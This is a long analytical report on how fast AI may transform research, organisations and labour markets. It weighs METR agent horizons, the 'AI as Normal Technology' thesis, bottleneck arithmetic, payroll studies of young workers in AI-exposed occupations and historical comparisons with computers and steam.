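Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's two figures gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. This horizon doubled roughly every five months, close to the trend on METR's tests. But the 80 percent horizon barely changed, going from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve rests on only two points, and the 80 percent values lie far outside the range of those points. Researchers may also have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

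Naam reaches a similar result. He puts the 80 percent horizon at 16 minutes using OpenAI's data, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes using Google's data. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. This gap matters for the loop because an agent that fails one time in five needs someone to check its work, and that person's time limits how much research the company can delegate.

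The agents are also much better at some parts of research than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The researchers who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's latest models, but some of those who worked on the first stage said they had developed ideas with an agent.

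METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly tuned record in the NanoGPT speedrun. The best two made training about 1 and 1.5 percent faster. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each percentage point, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. METR estimates that people were cheaper than all six models at budgets above $3,300, and cheaper than some of them at any budget.

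METR found no bottleneck likely to stop faster progress at Anthropic within a year, but its view changed several times during the review and it isn't confident. A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research division suggests computing power is scarcer than staff. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's people, but only 30 percent of its computing power, to keep their best coding agents for three months.

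## Will slow-changing organisations delay the effects?

However fast language models improve, most of their effects can follow only after companies, hospitals and courts change how they work. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this will take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known case for a slow transition.

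"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed a great deal. It argues that the effects would arrive gradually even if progress in the laboratory sped up without limit, and it calls this the median outcome without giving it a probability. It does not predict that models will stop improving.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered a transformation within decades quite fast. Even Gates, who worries about AI's speed, expects the transition to take about 20 years. Much of the dispute is therefore over whether it will take a few years or a few decades, and even a few decades would be faster than the transition to steam power.

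### Four stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new technology to its effects into four stages. The table uses the version from Narayanan's July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), which takes its examples from software. The original essay called the last two stages "adoption" and "diffusion".

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
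|---|---|---|
| Methods: what the models can do | Language models | Computing power, cost, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products: tools built on the models | Coding agents | Trials in real use, where errors are costly |
| Early adoption: people learn to use the tools | Programmers working out how to get dependable code from agents | Habits, and the time it takes to learn the risks |
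| Adaptation: organisations and laws change | Possibly, firms writing their own software instead of buying it | Regulation, and the need for many people to change together |

Narayanan says that the fourth stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software.

The gap between the first two stages explains why he and Kapoor distrust test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards knowledge that a model can recall, while much of a lawyer's work requires judgement. Learning from practice can also be much slower outside the laboratory. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and new data, but they took over two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads. Organisations also have a lot of unwritten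 knowledge, so this learning may have to happen separately in each industry or company.

AI researchers seem to make a similar distinction. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a large survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to put the machines to work. The 69-year gap is a poor estimate of the delay, because rewording the question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, and the previous survey's date for full automation was 48 years later.

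One reply is that language models are easier to put to new uses than motors were, because people can tell them what to do in ordinary language. OODA Loop's *Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption* (2025) gives this as a reason for the models' fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the point for some products, such as translation software, which they say language models have made almost trivial to build.

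A bolder reply is that capable AI could help install itself. People had to redesign factories to make good use of the dynamo, but an AI agent might read a firm's records, question its staff and rewrite its software. In 2025, AI companies were still sending people to do this work. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes OpenAI engineers working with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to set up advice on pesticides. Better models may need fewer such engineers, but they would still need data that firms may not want to share.

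### Where mistakes are dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest in safety-critical uses. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

This kind of caution can be justified. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

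Regulators enforce many of these limits, and competition can strengthen them. Cruise, a self-driving car company, took more risks than its rival Waymo, then lost its licence and fell behind.

However, the list covers tools that institutions chose, and a professional can use a chatbot without waiting for an institution to choose it. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this figure includes routine uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

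Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain that slow diffusion applies to jobs but not to deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Hospitals could therefore face new cyberattacks soon, even if accountants' work changes slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan's case about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well societies prepare. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of jobs but thinks the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons justifies extraordinary government measures.

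### What do the adoption surveys show?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a technology, from diffusion, which requires people to use it and change how they work. They therefore give more weight to the share of working hours that involved AI in 2024 than to the number of users. Bick and colleagues first estimated that share at 0.5 to 3.5 percent. They put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about a quarter more productive while using AI.

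Some researchers conclude that, depending on the measure, AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer did. That is possible, but the old survey of computer use lacks the data on hours needed to test it.

Another of their examples is the slow uptake of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after these became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users tried them on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. This suggests that a better product can remove some barriers almost at once, although it does not show that people changed how they worked.

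They also dismiss ChatGPT's first 100 million users as curious people trying something new, and write that the total apparently grew to only 200 million over the next year. By OpenAI's later counts, growth then sped up again.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes instead that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* finds only limited evidence on how intensively people use models, but suggests that individuals are probably using them much more than before.

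AI use within firms remains narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of the American firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Adoption was much higher, at 50 to 60 percent, among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

Narayanan and Kapoor first thought AI adoption feels so fast because of a cognitive bias: the change people are living through tends to seem bigger than the ones they have already adapted to. They now think the feeling has a real cause. People who got the internet in the 1990s had years to prepare while computers became cheaper, connections faster and websites more numerous. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant access has made diffusion itself only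 slightly faster. Even so, the constant decisions could be a strain long before AI has changed anyone's job.

### How bottlenecks limit the gains

Suppose a process takes ten working days and AI makes 80 percent of it ten times as fast. Those eight days shrink to 0.8, the other two stay the same, and the whole process takes 2.8 days. It is about 3.6 times as fast as before, not ten. The general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is

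overall gain in speed = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that AI affects, and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share.

| Share of the process that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Extending AI to more of the process can matter more than speeding up the steps it already does. If AI does its steps ten times as fast, raising its share of the process from 80 to 95 percent nearly doubles the overall speedup. So the dispute is largely about whether people will keep doing the remaining steps.

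Narayanan thinks that many slow-changing organisations will delay the effects in software. He estimates that writing and debugging code was originally only about a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build and, later, testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. If he is right, instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. He adds that the rest of the work may be growing. If it grew by a fifth, coding ten times as fast would make the whole job only 1.2 times as fast. His estimate is rough, though, and agents may take over other parts of the job. OpenAI's agents, for example, already do well at monitoring training runs.

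AI's share may often be low elsewhere too. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the slow steps slow. Some gains also cancel out. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit produce more documents, their lawyers get more done but the case may take just as long.

The calculation measures how long one item takes, not how much an organisation can produce. Narayanan's example of a bottleneck is clinical trials for a new treatment, which often take 10 to 15 years. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, each trial would still take as long, but companies could run more trials at once if they had enough money and volunteers.

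Unreliable models are another bottleneck. Narayanan's team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Their accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, which a firm could then safely hand over. But if it fails unpredictably at any task, someone has to check everything. If unreliability is holding firms back, the delay comes partly from the models, and more reliable ones could end it in much less than decades.

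Amodei argues that start-ups can either help slow organisations adopt AI or take their customers. The history of American factories offers some support for this, because redesigning a factory around electric motors made most sense in a new building. But a start-up can't simply replace a court or an air traffic control system. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are now obvious. Even companies like Waymo and Cruise, which had no old way of driving to give up, still had to make their cars safe on real roads.

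### Steam engines, horses and national differences

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, reaches a similar conclusion in *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024). Someone who saw Newcomen's steam engine in 1712 might have correctly predicted that engines would replace horses, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Early engines could only push and pull, so the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water back upstream and let it turn a water wheel.

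For a long time, engines increased the demand for horses. Railways carried goods over long distances, but horses had to bring them to and from the station. The 1860 American agricultural census reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". An occupation can therefore grow for decades before a technology replaces it, so early growth in employment is weak evidence that the jobs are safe.

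Crawford guesses that the transition to AI will also take decades. His account of steam supports this less than it seems to, because most of the obstacles he lists were faults in the engines, which were weak, wasteful and heavy. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, so powered tractors had to wait for the internal combustion engine. If such faults caused the delay, a technology that improves much faster should also spread faster. Several weaknesses Crawford saw in the AI of 2024, such as its limited use of tools, have since shrunk. Electric motors are a better example of organisations delaying a technology's effects, because factories had working motors long before they had layouts suited to them.

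Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whom Narayanan and Kapoor name as an influence, argues from history that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology throughout its economy than from inventing it. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, for example, but Ding attributes the rise of the United States to the spread of new machine tools through many industries, helped by widespread training in practical engineering. On his account, the delay before a technology spreads depends on how many people have the right skills, so a country can shorten it through education and policy.

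Amodei accepts that diffusion may be slow but thinks this only delays the effects. His argument is strongest against people who treat a delay as a reason to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people adapt during the delay. As AI takes over a task, the task becomes cheaper and people move on to work that AI can't yet do, including work that may not exist today. They expect that work to consist increasingly of directing and controlling AI systems. Their argument requires new work to appear about as fast as old work disappears, so it would fail if AI learned the new tasks as quickly as people did.

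### Are language models more like print than steam?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. These may be a better comparison than steam and electricity. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into a single number, and a language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text. Such summaries leave things out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks followed a few key figures and paid little attention to the growing trouble in housing.

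The comparison suggests that some effects won't have to wait for companies to reorganise, though it doesn't supply a timetable. Someone can switch from a newspaper to a chatbot for news without anyone's permission, and the newspaper loses a reader straight away. Farrell and colleagues discuss effects of this kind, such as a more uniform culture and more power for those who own the models. They believe their comparison implies a greater potential impact from AI. They also point out that editors, libel laws and deposit insurance, which limited the harm from print and markets, took sustained effort to create.

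The claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents is less convincing, because companies have since turned the models into agents that carry out long tasks with little help. Print is still a useful comparison for a chatbot that answers questions, but less so for a system that writes and tests software.

### What would show who is right?

Narayanan and Kapoor make few predictions with dates, and a claim that change will take decades is hard to refute in the first few years. When the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent, asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on political and institutional choices.

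*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists two events that should make people revise slow forecasts: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The latest figures from METR and Anthropic suggest that both may be getting closer. But better models would not change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, because their argument already allows for fast progress in the laboratory.

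They have become more cautious about AI that improves itself. In 2025 they said their argument would hold even if AI learned to do this, though they admitted in a footnote that they would then be more likely to be wrong. In 2026 Narayanan said the framework holds unless a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He still argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

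The following table draws out what each side's argument implies. Only some of the entries are predictions that either side has made explicitly.

| Observation | If effects are slow | If effects are fast |
|---|---|---|
| The world in 2027 | Much like 2025 | Visibly different |
| A company's AI builds its own successor | Most jobs change little for years | Many jobs change within a few years |
| Agents become reliable enough to work unchecked | Firms need decades to reorganise around them | Firms that delay soon lose their customers |
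| AI in medicine and the courts | People keep making the important decisions | Institutions soon hand many of them over |
| Forecasts of elections and other political events | AI does no better than trained teams with simple tools | AI clearly does better |

The last row tests a different part of their argument, that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real tasks. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. This prediction will be harder to judge because they don't count most existing experiments. In one, people gave a £20 bonus to charity, but many people give to charity anyway.

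The test in the third row may be the fairest, because it measures the delay only from when the models are good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to have large effects in a particular field. Researchers could then measure how long the effects take to follow. Software will probably provide the first result, since programmers adopted agents early. If the software industry reorganised itself within three or four years of that point, that would be strong evidence against a delay of decades, at least for work that needs no physical equipment or regulator's approval.

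## How soon have effects on jobs and output appeared?

By June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. This gap is the most discussed sign that language models have begun to affect jobs. Total employment shows no comparable loss, and economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Effects on output are even harder to find in national figures, although AI speeds up many individual tasks.

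### Young workers in exposed occupations

The 19 percent figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for employers of over 26 million Americans. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups, using published ratings of how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks.

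From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gives a shortfall of 15 percent for July 2025. An earlier version of the paper reported 16 percent, but its method adjusted for events at each firm, so that figure isn't directly comparable with these.

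Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Across all ages, employment grew by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large loss of jobs among them barely changes the total.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

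The best evidence that AI played a part comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Among the youngest workers, employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in how far an occupation's use leaned towards handing over tasks. This effect shrank steadily with age. In occupations where people mostly worked with the model, young workers' employment did not fall, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and complements knowledge gained from experience.

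The economists do not claim to have shown cause and effect, and their paper gives several reasons for caution. One is that exposed occupations employ more graduates. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9 and was barely distinguishable from chance. This adjustment is hard to interpret because it may remove either a separate cause, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, or part of the effect of AI, if AI replaces what colleges teach.

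The exposed occupations were also falling behind before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, they peaked in mid-2020 at about 13 points above their 2018–19 level and have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the pandemic boom by late 2022. The other 17 took them below their 2018–19 level, which is harder to explain as a return to normal.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 points in the ADP sample, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true gap there could be zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most on education, health care and public administration, where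 the survey shows exposed young workers gaining ground, though a 2024 change in the Census Bureau's population weights distorts the comparison. ADP's records also include few very small firms, so they could miss young people who went to work for start-ups. The 19 percent is therefore a poor estimate for the United States as a whole, even if the direction is right.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

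Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that economists may have mistaken the effects of remote work for effects of AI. Occupations that people can do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI. When Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by suitability for remote work and by exposure to AI, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

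Remote work could plausibly hurt junior employees. Managers find it harder to supervise juniors they rarely see, and the juniors learn more slowly from colleagues. Firms hire juniors partly for the skills they will develop, so slower learning makes them a worse investment.

Lambert and Schindler tested whether AI or remote work better explained the fall in junior hiring, using 243 million hires from online CVs and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The junior share fell about five percentage points more for financial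 analysts than for construction carpenters. Firms and regions that actually advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors over the next three years.

The timing also favours their account. David Deming, one of the economists behind the American survey of AI use, points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Both explanations may be partly right, as his title suggests, if remote work turned junior office jobs into sets of written tasks that AI could then take over.

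Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adjusting their figures for remote work, which reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15. Among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, employment of young workers still grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher. They also applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to the payroll records and still found a link with AI. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from the use of different data. Payroll records are more reliable than online CVs, but they cover one company's clients in one country.

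The gap in the payroll data has kept widening since Lambert and Schindler's data end. This is some evidence against remote work as the cause, since remote work had spread years earlier, although employers may have taken time to change whom they hire. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI. They studied only the balance between junior and senior hires, and only up to 2025.

### Little effect in Denmark or in unemployment

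The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had better information about who used AI, because they asked Danish workers in exposed occupations about their use of chatbots. They then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. According to Esposito and Zhang, the study found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out changes larger than 2 percent two years after adoption.

The Danish results conflict with the American payroll study less than they may seem to. The Danish evidence on pay and hours comes mostly from people who already had jobs, whereas the American losses fell mostly on people whom firms didn't hire. The Danish results also come from a time when most people used AI as a chatbot and few could give it long tasks. They are strong evidence against large early effects on existing workers, but much weaker evidence about beginners in 2026.

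Unemployment figures give another reason to doubt that AI had displaced many people by early 2025. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, divided American workers into five groups by their exposure to AI. From 2022 to the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. The most exposed workers are also better educated, which usually protects people from unemployment, so the comparison could hide a modest effect of AI.

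Companies' explanations for job cuts are less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that employers attributed 55,000 American job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5 percent of the total, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. Even the AI figure may be too high. The consultancy Oxford Economics suspects that some firms blame AI because it sounds better to investors than admitting they hired too many people.

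### Is the mix of occupations changing faster than before?

Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution compared how much the mix of occupations changed in the months after AI, computers and the internet each arrived. If AI were destroying some kinds of work and creating others unusually quickly, the mix should change unusually quickly too.

Their measure is the dissimilarity index:

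dissimilarity = ½ × the sum of |share at the end − share at the start| over all occupations

Suppose a town's workers are 50 percent clerks, 30 percent nurses and 20 percent programmers, and three years later they are 44, 33 and 23 percent. The shares have changed by 6, 3 and 3 points, which add up to 12, and half of that is 6. So 6 percent of the workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. The formula halves the sum because each person who changes occupation lowers one share and raises another.

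Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix of jobs in the United States changed slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, to August 2025, than in the early years of computers and the internet. The difference from the internet period was only about one percentage point. Most of the change began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it, and was already under way in 2021 according to Nolan (2025), who covered the study for Fortune.

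The researchers also found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had barely changed, and that the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs had not grown. They concluded that AI had so far followed the gradual course that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

This is one of the few comparisons that measure all three technologies in the same way, but the index is coarse. The researchers acknowledge that it would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one. It might miss the fall in employment among young workers, because that fall affects a small age group and is largely offset by older workers in the same occupations. The index also misses changes within an occupation, such as when a programmer now mostly checks code written by AI.

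Noise could make recent change look faster than it was. The shares come from a survey, so they would differ a little between two dates even if nothing had changed, and the formula counts every difference as positive, so random differences don't cancel out. Fewer Americans now answer the survey than in the 1980s and 1990s, which makes the recent shares noisier. Measured change that is slightly faster than it was with earlier technologies is therefore weak evidence that the labour market is changing faster, but a large effect of AI would probably still have shown up in the data.

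### From faster tasks to national output

AI's effects on output are clearest for single tasks. In an early study, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents whose employer gradually gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the newest agents gained the most. The setting suited AI well, since conversations were short and repetitive and results were easy to count.

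Software development shows why gains like this may not lead to lasting increases in output. Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that did not. The adopters at first added far more code, but the increase faded within a few months. Their code also became more complex and triggered more warnings from fault-checking programs, and these changes lasted. The researchers found that the accumulated problems slowed later work. Volunteers run many of these projects, so firms that pay people to review code may do better.

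Developers can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer, much improved tools, it thought that they probably did save time, but the comparison was unreliable because many developers were unwilling to do tasks without AI.

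Most firms have not noticed an effect from AI. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent said that it had changed neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years. Executives may overlook small gains, and their answers are estimates rather than figures from company accounts. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

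Part of the reason may be that firms mostly added chatbots to existing work. The Brookings article predicts larger effects on jobs when firms rebuild whole processes around AI, and some appear to have begun doing so. Appel and colleagues found that businesses handed tasks over to Claude in 77 percent of their use through Anthropic's programming interface, which connects Claude directly to a company's software. The figure for people using the ordinary Claude chatbot was about 50 percent.

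By a rough calculation, little of this should be visible yet in national productivity. Bick and colleagues estimated that 1 to 7 percent of American working hours involved AI in late 2024. If people were a quarter more productive during those hours and used all the time they saved to do more work, output per hour would have been 0.25 to 1.75 percent higher. Spread over the two years after ChatGPT's release, that is between 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points a year.

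American productivity growth varies by more than that for other reasons. Output per hour fell in 2022 and grew by more than 2 percent in 2024. Growth since 2023 has been faster than in the decade before the pandemic, which could reflect an effect of AI, but the improvement began when very little work involved AI. Even a contribution near the top of the range would be hard to separate from the recovery after the pandemic.

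### Do job losses appear before job creation?

Esposito and Zhang argue that early employment data make a new technology look worse for workers than it is, because payroll statistics record lost work sooner than new work. An established software company can use AI to answer customers' questions almost at once, since it already has customers asking them. Someone who uses AI to start a company still has to finish a product, test it and find buyers before hiring anyone.

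Their model makes the delay precise. Suppose AI leads people to start *E* extra projects a year, and a share *v* of unfinished projects reaches the market each year. For a short time *t* after the change,

extra unfinished projects ≈ *E* × *t*

extra finished products ≈ ½ × *v* × *E* × *t*²

If 1,000 extra projects start each year and projects are completed at a rate of 20 percent a year, there will be about 250 extra projects after three months but only about 6 extra products on sale. After a year, there will be roughly 1,000 extra projects and 100 extra products. The number of extra products grows sixteenfold when the time quadruples, so a researcher who counts products early will find almost no increase.

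Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million on balance. By 1998, firms that had first hired people in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of payroll workers. Many of the new jobs lasted, since the firms founded in a given year together still had about 80 percent of their original employment five years later.

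These totals say little about computers, though. A firm in its first year can only add jobs, so new firms would appear to create most net employment in any decade, with or without a new technology. Esposito and Zhang accept that the totals do not identify an effect of technology. Their comparison of 84 industries is more relevant. It measures how strongly each industry was exposed to the automation patents of the 1980s, and gives employment changes since 1978 as a percentage of the industry's employment in that year:

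| Effect of one standard deviation more exposure | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in firms that existed before 1977 | −4.95 points (standard error 1.84) | −9.39 points (6.57) |
| Employment in newer firms | +0.82 points (1.28) | +5.94 points (7.17) |

The estimates show losses first and gains later, as the thesis predicts, but only the early loss is clearly different from zero. The standard errors for 1998 are about as large as the estimated gains or larger, so the data are consistent with newer firms having made up for all of the losses or none. The deep recession that reached its bottom in 1982 is another possible cause of the early loss, since it may have hit industries with many automatable jobs hardest.

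Counts of new job titles give conflicting dates for when computers created new work. In one count, job titles added during the 1980s made up 3.8 percent of American labour in 1990, while titles added during the 1990s made up 11.4 percent in 2000, which suggests that computers created new work late. The economist Jeff Lin used a different starting list of titles and found that the share in new work fell, from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000.

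Job losses could look larger than they are if statistics are slow to record new work, even when the total amount of work hardly changes. In Esposito and Zhang's simulation of gains spread over seven years, the dip in paid hours looks two and a half to four times as deep if new work takes an average of one to three years to enter the statistics. Hours then appear to recover after 8 to 12 years instead of about 7. Payroll counts already miss some new work. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls gained 0.89 million jobs, though many of those businesses are part-time and nobody knows how many AI helped create.

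There are early signs of the creation that the thesis predicts. Two studies found that business formation rose in industries where AI can help with more of the work, by more than 10 percent in one study and about 20 percent in the other. They counted mainly applications, registrations and start-ups. Payrolls showed no clear difference by exposure up to early 2026. Existing workplaces in industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models lost an estimated 1.1 points more employment than average, but the standard error was 1.9, so the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

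The thesis is a good reason not to treat the fall in employment among young people as a forecast for everyone, but it isn't evidence that jobs will return, because the first years of a permanent loss would look the same. Even in the model, paid hours are still 0.5 percent lower after 15 years if people take more of their income gains as leisure. Both researchers also work for micro1, a company that recruits people to train and test AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates work.

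### How far do effects trail adoption?

A quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, but national productivity growth did not surge until 1995, 11 years later. AI had passed the same level of use by August 2024 at the latest. By November 2026, at least two years and three months later, no clear effect on national output had appeared. If the delay were as long as it was for computers, the effect would appear in about 2035.

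The first signs of job losses came sooner for both technologies. The shortfall among older firms in exposed industries was visible by 1982, five years after the first home computers and one year after the IBM PC. The Stanford economists first reported the gap among young workers in August 2025, six and a half years after GPT-2 and less than three after ChatGPT. From either starting point, these signs came no faster for AI than for personal computers. But personal computers can hardly explain much of the 1982 shortfall, because so few people used them then and the patents behind that measure covered many other kinds of automation.

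Clerical work is a fairer comparison because computers took over much of it directly. Its share of American employment declined gradually over decades. A 19 percent gap in less than four years is fast by that standard, but it applies to one age group, and remote work or education may have caused part of it.

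## Why would a faster transition be harder on a society?

People need years to learn a new occupation, and much of the change in a workforce happens only as older workers retire and younger ones take different jobs. If a technology changes work faster than this, more people lose jobs they had expected to keep. Amodei and Gates both make this argument, but they also raise worries that would remain even if the change were slow.

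### Amodei's four reasons

Amodei begins with the way farm workers coped with machines. Better ploughs first made farmers more productive. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole steps, and farmers did more of the work that was left. Even when machines do 90 percent of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did almost everything, and by then people could move to factories and later to offices. Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same course, for four reasons:

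- Speed: AI is improving faster than people can adjust to changes in their jobs or find new ones.
- Cognitive breadth: entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so someone who can't find work in one field can normally try another. AI could disrupt all three at once, and it could also do many of the new jobs that would usually replace them.
- Progress up the ladder of ability: Anthropic's models went from mediocre programmers to very strong ones. If AI advances through other office work in the same way, it will first displace people of lower intellectual ability, which retraining can't easily change. Amodei fears that they could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".
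- Quick filling of gaps: a new machine usually leaves something for people to do, such as loading it with raw material. But AI companies look for tasks that their models do badly and train the next models on them, often closing the gap within months.

Amodei concedes that labour markets could eventually recover if speed were the only problem. He doubts they would recover mainly because of AI's breadth, since even a slow technology would leave people with no other work to move into if it could eventually do every job. Speed more directly affects how long people can rely on tasks that AI can't yet do. Such a task can support much of a career if AI takes 20 years to learn it, but not if AI learns it within six months.

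His point about the ladder of ability fits the early evidence least well, because inexperience seems so far to have mattered more than low ability. The American payroll data show that employment has fallen among young people in occupations that employ many graduates, and in the study of customer support, AI helped the newest agents most.

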